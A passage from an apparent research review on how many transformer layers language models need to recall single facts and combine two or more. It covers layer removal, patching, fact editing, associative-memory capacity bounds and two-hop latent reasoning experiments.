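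They therefore removed layers from Llama-3-8B according to the accuracy lost without them. At each step they tried every remaining layer, removed the one whose absence did the least damage on a task's training questions, and started again. They scored the shortened model on separate test questions, without healing. The table compares this method with removal by similarity, after each had taken away a quarter of the model:

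| Test | Full model | Removal by similarity | Removal by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.1% | 44.1% | 63.0% |
| HellaSwag | 78.9% | 69.5% | 71.5% |

Removing layers by similarity lowers MMLU by 21 points and HellaSwag by 9, while removing them by accuracy lowers MMLU by 2 and HellaSwag by 7. Which test appears to need more layers therefore depends on the method. It also depends on how many layers are removed, because the similarity method reproduced Gromov and colleagues' pattern in this model when only a few were gone. The math score was more sensitive to removal, but it too fell only slightly after the loss of two well-chosen layers.

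These results show that Llama-3-8B can answer MMLU questions almost as well without a quarter of its weights. A readout from the complete model can therefore correctly show an answer appearing at a depth of 20 but overstate how many layers the answer needs. Because the results come from choosing layers separately for each task, they don't identify a single set of layers that stores facts.

Fine-tuning after removal makes the choice of layers even less important. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned, even choosing the layers at random gave competitive results. A fine-tuned model can show that a certain number of layers is enough, but it is poor evidence about which layers the original model relied on.

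Comparisons of internal states seem to support a division between knowledge in early layers and reasoning in later ones, but they are weaker evidence than removal. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared fast and slow thinking modes in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The states were similar in lower layers and diverged in higher ones, which the paper interprets as shared retrieval followed by additional reasoning. But the two modes also produce different text, so the higher layers would diverge anyway because they were predicting different words. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) more cautiously treats the division as a hypothesis to test.

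### Skipping a layer at earlier words

Removing a layer from the whole model affects every position at once. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) also skipped layers at only some positions, which shows how deep in the model a word's state is still used to predict later words.

They mostly used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten GSM8K problems. For each layer s, they ran a problem normally, ran it again without layer s, and measured how much this changed what each later layer l adds to the state:

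change at layer l = |c_l − c′_l| / |c_l|

where c_l is the layer's addition in the normal run and c′_l its addition in the run without layer s. They kept the largest change over all positions and problems, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still count.

Skipping a layer in the first half substantially changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly makes independent adjustments to the prediction. Their measure of output change covers the whole probability distribution, so a large change doesn't necessarily mean that a different word became the most likely.

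They then skipped the layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, except for a few near the top. If factual prompts behave the same way, skipping layer 50 at "France" would hardly change what happens at "is", and any recall at the subject position would have to happen by about layer 40 to be useful.

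Csordás and colleagues also looked for the last layer at which a prompt token's state still affects the answer. They replaced the state with an average state from many GSM8K texts, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the change in the predicted answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing a token's state in the second half of the model had little effect on either an arithmetic problem or a question that combines two facts. These are individual examples, but they are broadly consistent with Bau Lab's blocking experiment, in which the final position used information from the subject mainly between 40% and 70% of the way through the model.

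### Patching the final position

Patching approaches the same question from the other end, by testing how early the final position has everything it needs. Take the France and Italy prompts, and let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Curth and colleagues measure a patch's success with a score that has this form:

recovery = (D_patched − D_Italy) / (D_France − D_Italy)

They set negative values to zero. If D is 4 on the France prompt, −5 on the Italy prompt and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 6/9, or 67%. A score near 100% after patching "is" at layer 20 would mean the answer hardly depends on the subject position after that layer.

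Recall could still finish later, because the patched state may carry only the country's name, as the final position does for several layers in Merullo and colleagues' Poland example. The answer could also have been ready at the subject position long before attention moved it. The layer at which patching starts to work therefore measures when information arrives, which may be before or after retrieval.

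Curth and colleagues applied this test to their family stories, with up to 30 stories for each setting. Models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relations was longer. The stories state every relation the model needs, so the results show how information moves within a prompt and don't measure how many layers a model takes to retrieve a fact from its weights.

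Ruscio and Thompson's transfers between phrasings involve stored facts, but both prompts were about the same subject, so the later layers could still have been using the subject position in the failing prompt. Copying the state into a prompt about a different subject would test whether the transfer works independently of that position.

### Editing a fact at other layers

Changing the weights tests whether a fact has to be at a particular depth. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J carries each of 652 facts that it completes correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues then tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single MLP layer with a method called ROME, and compared the results.

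They measured the edit's success by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If an edit raises the probability of the false answer from 0.1 to 0.91, the score is 0.81/0.9, or 90%. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except 28, the last. However, tracing located many of the facts outside the layers that editors usually choose, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

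The correlation between tracing effects and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, at layer 6. This suggests that facts are not necessarily easiest to change where the model carries them. In a regression, the choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. ROME makes its edit at the end of the subject's name, and after layer 28 no attention remains to carry a change from there to the final position, so an edit at that layer will usually fail, whatever the fact. Nearly every edit at the other layers succeeds, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain.

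Hase and colleagues' other tests partly answer this objection. They again found no relationship when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects that should stay unchanged, or used GPT-2 XL or another set of facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model answer correctly when noise was added to the subject, as in causal tracing. Across four editing methods, the edit layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in these tests, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

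They defend causal tracing for its original purpose of finding where a running model carries information. It helped show that the last subject token is important, and editing works better at that token than at others. They treat the best place to change a fact as a separate question, and suggest that the mismatch arises because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

GPT-J can express a new association stored at layer 5 or at layer 25. After an edit at layer 25, only three layers remain to carry the association to the final position. The fact therefore didn't have to be stored at its original depth. But each edit strongly promotes one answer to one prompt, so the result doesn't show that thousands of facts would all stay accurate if moved to the same layer.

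### Used depth and required depth

Trained models may use many layers just because they have them. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps, one for every pair of layers, to predict the states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. This fits Gao's finding that answers emerged at almost the same relative depth in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. If so, an answer that appears 16 layers later in the larger model doesn't need 16 more steps of computation.

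Csordás and colleagues also calculated an average depth of use,

depth score = Σ_l l · e_l / Σ_l e_l

where e_l is the effect of layer l on later positions. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts that a question combined, though they used only 20 examples for each level. Curth and colleagues found some evidence the other way. In several of their larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers to easier family stories began to appear several layers before answers to harder ones. Neither study establishes the smallest number of layers that would be enough, because both measure models whose training gave them no clear reason to finish early.

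The minimum depth for recall is partly a mathematical question. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can answer every question in a simplified recall task if it has enough parameters.

Their basic component is an associative memory, a matrix that turns the vector for an input into the vector for its stored answer. If e_x is the vector for a country and u_x the vector for its capital, the matrix is

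M = Σ_x u_x e_xᵀ

where each term is a table of products between the entries of the two vectors. Here is an example with four facts and vectors of length two:

| Country | Country vector | Capital | Capital vector | M applied to the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | Paris | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Italy | (−1, 0) | Rome | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Poland | (0, 1) | Warsaw | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
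| Spain | (0, −1) | Madrid | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |

The four terms add up to a matrix that swaps the input vector's two entries and doubles them. For France the result is (0, 2), which gives "Paris" a score of 2, "Rome" −2, and the other two capitals 0. Multiplying once by this matrix, which has only four entries, recalls any of the four capitals.

This small example works because Rome's vector is the opposite of Paris's, just as Italy's is the opposite of France's. Nichani and colleagues instead assume that all vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. Applying M to France then gives

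M e_France = u_France + Σ_(x ≠ France) (e_x · e_France) u_x

The first term is the vector for Paris, and the sum is interference from the other facts. For vectors with d entries, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d. Each other fact therefore changes the score of a wrong capital by about 1/d, up or down with equal chance, so N facts together change it by about √N/d. For d = 1,600, the width of the largest GPT-2, 25,600 facts give interference of about 160/1,600 = 0.1, compared with a score of about 1 for "Paris". The number of facts can therefore grow roughly in proportion to d², the number of entries in the matrix, but is lower by a logarithmic factor because the right answer must score higher than all of the thousands of wrong ones.

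This matrix needs a different answer for each input. Its capacity can fall to about d if many inputs share an answer, as many people share a native language. An MLP can store such facts more efficiently. In the paper's construction, the MLP's hidden units raise the dot products to a higher power, which makes interference much smaller. For example, a dot product of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when cubed. The number of facts the MLP can store then grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

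### Recall in a single layer

A factual question names a relation as well as a subject, so the model has to combine "France" with "capital". Nichani and colleagues place one subject token and one relation token at random positions among irrelevant tokens, with a marker at the end. Attention at the marker picks out the subject and relation and adds their vectors. The MLP then uses the sum to look up the answer.

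They also give a version without an MLP. Attention turns the subject into a mixture of all its answers, and the relation into a mixture of all the answers it can have. Suppose the only facts are the capitals and presidents of France and Italy. Ignoring interference, the scores for the capital of France are:

| Candidate | From "France" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
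| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| France's president | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy's president | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lookup returns "Paris" because it is the only candidate that both words support. This works only if no two relations share an answer, which Nichani and colleagues assume throughout. If a country had a president named "Rome", the lookup could fail.

With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts. The MLP version needs a number of MLP parameters roughly proportional to S × R, and enough attention capacity to pick out S + R different tokens. The attention-only version can store the facts in its attention parameters instead. Beyond proving that suitable weights exist, Nichani and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on this task and found that the largest set of facts the models could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

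No arrangement could do much better. Suppose there are 32 subjects and 32 relations, and each relation has eight possible answers. Each of the 1,024 facts is a choice among eight answers, which takes three bits to store. The model's weights must therefore hold at least 3,072 bits, plus some information about which eight answers belong to each relation, however many layers the weights are spread across.

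In principle, then, looking up a single fact needs only one layer. In a one-layer model, the answer would first be readable at a relative depth of 100%, so relative depth tells us little about the minimum number of layers needed. But the task leaves out much of what a language model has to do. Each subject is a single token, whereas a real model often has to combine the tokens of a name before it can recognize the person. The task also has only one way to express each relation and one correct answer for each question. A model that handles ordinary text may need several layers to work out what the prompt is asking before it can look anything up.

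Capacity can also force some facts into later layers. A model needs at least ten layers to store ten times as many facts as one of its layers can hold. Even if it fills the earliest layers first, the average fact will be in layer 5.5, and the model can't retrieve a fact before it reaches the layer that stores it. A wider model could store the same facts in fewer layers. The depth needed for recall therefore depends on how many facts the model stores and how wide it is, as well as on the steps needed to look up each fact.

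## Recalling two facts in sequence

To complete "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", a model can first work out that the country is France and then look up the capital of France. Researchers call this a two-hop question and the entity that links the two facts, here France, the bridge entity. A model can recall a single fact at almost any layer, as long as enough layers remain to carry it to the output. For a two-hop question, the model must identify France before it reaches the layers that can look up the capital, because the layers run only once, from first to last.

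Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, derive a rough prediction from this. If every fact had one copy in a random layer, the first fact would be in the earlier layer half the time, so a model limited only by layer order should answer about 50% of two-hop questions. Extra copies would raise that figure. With two copies of each fact, the order is wrong only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which is one of six possible arrangements. So 83% of questions would have a usable order.

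### A 32-layer example

Suppose a model has 32 layers and can look up facts only in layers 5 to 15. It can complete "The capital of France is" because "France" is in the prompt, so those layers can look up its capital. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, layers 5 to 15 first add information about the tower, and attention extracts "France" only at layer 18. By then, the layers that could have looked up the capital have already run, so the model can't combine the two facts even though it stores both.

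| Case | "France" is ready at | Layers that can look up the capital | Lookup layers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18 | 5–15 | none |
| Faster first step | 9 | 5–15 | 10–15 |
| Second copy of the fact | 18 | 5–15 and 20–26 | 20–26 |
| "France" written out as text | start of the next pass | 5–15 | 5–15 |

Capitals may be a favorable case for the second copy. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues found that an MLP about four-fifths of the way through the model helps turn a country into its capital. Writing the bridge entity out works for any fact, because once the model has produced the word "France", the word becomes part of the prompt and all 32 layers run again.

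Writing also solves a problem that layer order leaves out. In Nichani and colleagues' associative memories, each matrix turns the input vector e of one entity into the answer vector u of another:

M₁ e_Tower = u_France

M₂ e_France = u_Paris

The first lookup produces u_France, but the second needs e_France. Unless the model has learned to convert one into the other, or to use either, the second lookup fails even if it happens in a later layer. If the model writes out "France", the next pass embeds it as e_France, like any other "France" in a prompt.

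### Evidence for each step

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two steps separately in three Llama 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of the song's title and recorded the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller", or "the singer" with a different relation, such as "a plagiarist". If the model had connected the original description with Stevie Wonder, the first token of his name should be more likely in the original prompt than in the altered one.

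For the second step, they nudged the state x at the end of the title in the direction that raises this log-probability fastest:

x′ = x + α · ∇ log P(Stevie)

They checked whether a very small nudge made the model's output more similar to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives each model's success rate at its best layer. Chance is 50% for every model.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
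|---|---|---|---|
| Name more likely than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Name more likely than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Nudge brings the output closer to the direct question | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first step becomes more reliable in the largest model, but the second doesn't. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why larger models improve faster on single facts than on combinations of facts.

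The 71% in the 7B model comes from the last layer, where no attention remains to carry the name to later positions. The readout there reflects what the model would predict directly after the title, so it can't be a step toward the mother's name. Results for the test with another relation peak about two-thirds of the way through, where later layers could still use the name. Both tests only compare two prompts, so "Stevie" could pass them while ranking thousandth, and neither test measures the depth at which the name first appears.

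Yang and colleagues also counted how often both steps succeeded on the same prompt. In the 7B model the rate was at most 46% with another song and 38% with another relation, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed 45% of the time, so the overall figures give little sign that the second step depends on the first. The evidence was much stronger for some kinds of question, such as those asking for the anthem of a country identified by its president.

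### The bridge entity in early layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared two-hop questions that models answered correctly with ones they failed despite knowing both facts. In one prompt, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the performer is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They read the model's hidden states with Patchscopes, inserting each one into a prompt that has the model name and describe an entity.

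They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the final position. These are the average layers at which each first appeared:

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity (correct / failed) | Final answer (correct / failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
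| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears before the final answer, as expected if the model takes the steps in order. Biran and colleagues also found signs of information passing from the song title to the final position, mostly in the middle layers. They infer that two-hop questions fail when the first step finishes too late.

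The averages support that explanation in only some of the models. On failed questions, the bridge entity appears clearly later in Llama 3 8B and somewhat later in Llama 3 70B and Pythia-12B. Llama 2 7B shows hardly any difference, and in the other two models the entity appears slightly earlier.

The method also tends to find entities early. Biran and colleagues inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt and generated three texts each time, so in a 32-layer model each state had about 96 chances to produce "John Lennon". A state that represents only the song could also produce the name if the model's remaining layers supplied the performer. Still, the method found the bridge entity in only 46–75% of the correctly answered questions, and the average layers are calculated from only those cases.

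### Feeding a late state back

If a model fails because "France" appears only after the lookup layers, moving it to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They run a prompt once and save the state at some position after a late layer. They then run the same prompt again and insert the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. In the 32-layer example, inserting the state from layer 18 at layer 4 could let layers 5 to 15 look up the capital.

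Biran and colleagues tried this with every pair of layers on each failed question, and counted the question as repaired if any pair produced the right answer. The number of pairs in the table is L(L − 1)/2 for a model with L layers.

| Model | Layer pairs | Repaired at the end of the description | Repaired at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
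| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

These repairs show that the model's existing weights can produce the right answer to many questions it normally gets wrong. The experimenter adds no facts and doesn't train the model, so the failure must come from how the model uses its existing knowledge in a normal run.

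The repairs don't show how often lateness is the cause, partly because trying so many pairs of layers can produce right answers by accident, and without a control we can't tell how many repairs are accidental. If each of 496 pairs had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, 39% of questions would count as repaired (1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶). Real pairs aren't independent, because neighboring layers have similar states, so accidents would probably repair fewer questions. The number of pairs can't explain the differences between models, because Llama 2 13B has more pairs than four of the other five models but the lowest repair rates.

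One control would be to choose a single pair of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half. Another would be to insert random changes of the same size, since a disturbance can help just by weakening the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that adding noise to the subject's embeddings often shifted a model's preference toward the right answer. Biran and colleagues report that correctly answered questions stayed correct 100% of the time, but this only means that, for each question, at least one pair of layers left the answer correct. They acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, since most users wouldn't know which pair to choose.

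At the final position in Llama 2 13B, moving late states to early layers worked best, as one would expect if the second lookup had run out of layers. The results at the end of the description fit that explanation less well, because the best source layers there were early ones. Biran and colleagues suggest that moving these early states gives the model another chance at the first lookup.

### Longer chains

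If a model resolves each step in order, longer chains should make the final answer appear later. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with Patchscopes on questions of two, three and four steps. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the average first appearances were:

| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the final position |
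|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On four-step questions, the final answer appears before even the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal after filtering out noisy Patchscopes outputs. They propose that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, without waiting for each step, and that later attention selects among them. On this view, back-patching works by restoring early recall of the later facts.

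An answer that appears at layer 4 of 32 could also be a guess. A question that ends by asking for a language or a continent has few likely answers, and Patchscopes may produce one from a state that contains only the answer's type. Decoy answers of the same type would help test this. When Liu and colleagues corrupted single states in Llama 3 8B, early states at the last few tokens affected the answer much less than states at the subject did. In GPT-J, the early states near the end mattered more. Llama's early answers may therefore be decodable without contributing much to its output.

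### When the prompt supplies the facts

A model could fail a two-hop question because its facts are in the wrong layers or because combining any two facts is difficult. One way to tell which is to put the facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to look them up in its weights.

Curth and colleagues do this with stories about families. In one, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to conclude that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories have two to ten steps, with 100 examples of each length and 14 possible answers, such as "mother" and "nephew".

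Words for family relations become readable about two-thirds of the way through these models. That measurement adds up the probabilities of all 14 words, including wrong answers, so it shows when the model has settled on the kind of word to output. The prompt supplies every fact, as it did when Merullo and colleagues tested copying a capital from the prompt. If a recalled fact becomes readable at a similar depth, that is therefore weak evidence that the model needed that many layers to look it up.

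Curth and colleagues found that only some of the larger models reached correct answers to easier stories in earlier layers. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of the chain's length. Because the stories contain all the necessary facts, the result concerns how models combine information and can't show which layers store it.

The depth at which models combine the relations also depends on training. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, family words became readable in much earlier layers than before, and answers to longer chains appeared in later layers than answers to shorter ones. These models did worse on chains longer than those in training. With only small changes to the attention weights, family words still became readable at about the original depth, and the models handled the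 longer chains without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had used all their layers for the training lengths and had none left for longer chains.

Combining two facts from the prompt can be difficult even for a fairly large model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asks for a birth year that can be found only by combining the two kinds of statement. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt. The model doesn't have to recall anything in this task, so badly placed facts can't be the only reason that models fail two-hop questions.

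### Excluding shortcuts

The Eiffel Tower prompt is a poor test of two-hop recall because the tower is in Paris. A model that has often seen the two names together can answer "Paris" without identifying the country. More generally, a model may get the final answer from the first entity alone, from the wording of the question, or from a training sentence that states the combined fact.

Biran and colleagues filtered out the first two kinds of shortcut by testing each model on prompts with parts removed. If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is", they excluded the question for that model. The Eiffel Tower prompt would fail this test if the model completed "The capital of the Eiffel Tower is" with "Paris". The filter removed 10–14% of 82,020 questions, depending on the model. It can't detect a combined fact that the model has memorized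 and recalls only when given the full description.

Balesni and colleagues invented facts so that the models could not have already memorized the combinations. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-hop question, to teach the models to combine facts. They then tested the models on two-hop questions for another 243 pairs. All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. When they answered without writing out the steps, their accuracy was no better than chance.

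Balesni and colleagues then tested the layer-order explanation in Llama 3 8B. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second, which should put the lookups in the right order. The model still failed. In another experiment, they trained it to make the bridge entity readable at the end of its description, using the logit lens at layer 10 as one of the training targets. The later layers still didn't use the bridge entity, even though it was readable in the first third of the network.

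These results may arise because the first lookup produces the bridge entity in a form that the second can't use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise cites earlier studies in which higher layers often failed to use a bridge entity that the model had retrieved correctly. But fine-tuning on a few hundred invented people may store facts differently from ordinary training, where a name occurs in many contexts.

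The models did better when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that the favorite programming language of Kevin, a fictional person, is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. It can't have read that combination during its original training, so this is good evidence that models can combine two separately learned facts without writing out the first answer. The experiment doesn't show which layers they use to do this.

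### Frontier models without written reasoning

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested larger commercial models on questions that combine real facts few texts would connect. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The answers vary enough that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions that work almost like names, such as "17th US president". The models had to answer immediately.

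Some prompts included filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-step questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's hidden reasoning can't be turned off. Greenblatt counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that undetected reasoning had substantially inflated the results.

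Missing knowledge explains few of the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Without writing out its reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4. But it could follow two or three steps perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem. It therefore seems to have more trouble using stored facts in sequence than following a chain of steps.

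A lack of layers doesn't easily explain why filler helps. In an ordinary transformer, a position at layer 19 can read what other positions had computed by layer 18, but no position can send those results back to layer 5. Filler gives the model more positions where it can work in parallel, but no more consecutive layers. If Gemini 3 Pro works this way, having too few layers can't be why it needs filler to answer some questions.

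Greenblatt also asked models to add the answers to several separate questions, which requires several facts but lets the model recall them at the same time. The models did better on these than on chains with the same number of facts, even though they also had to do the addition. This suggests that recalling facts in order adds to the difficulty. The difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected, and without access to the models' internal states, the experiment can't show at which layers the models failed on the chains.
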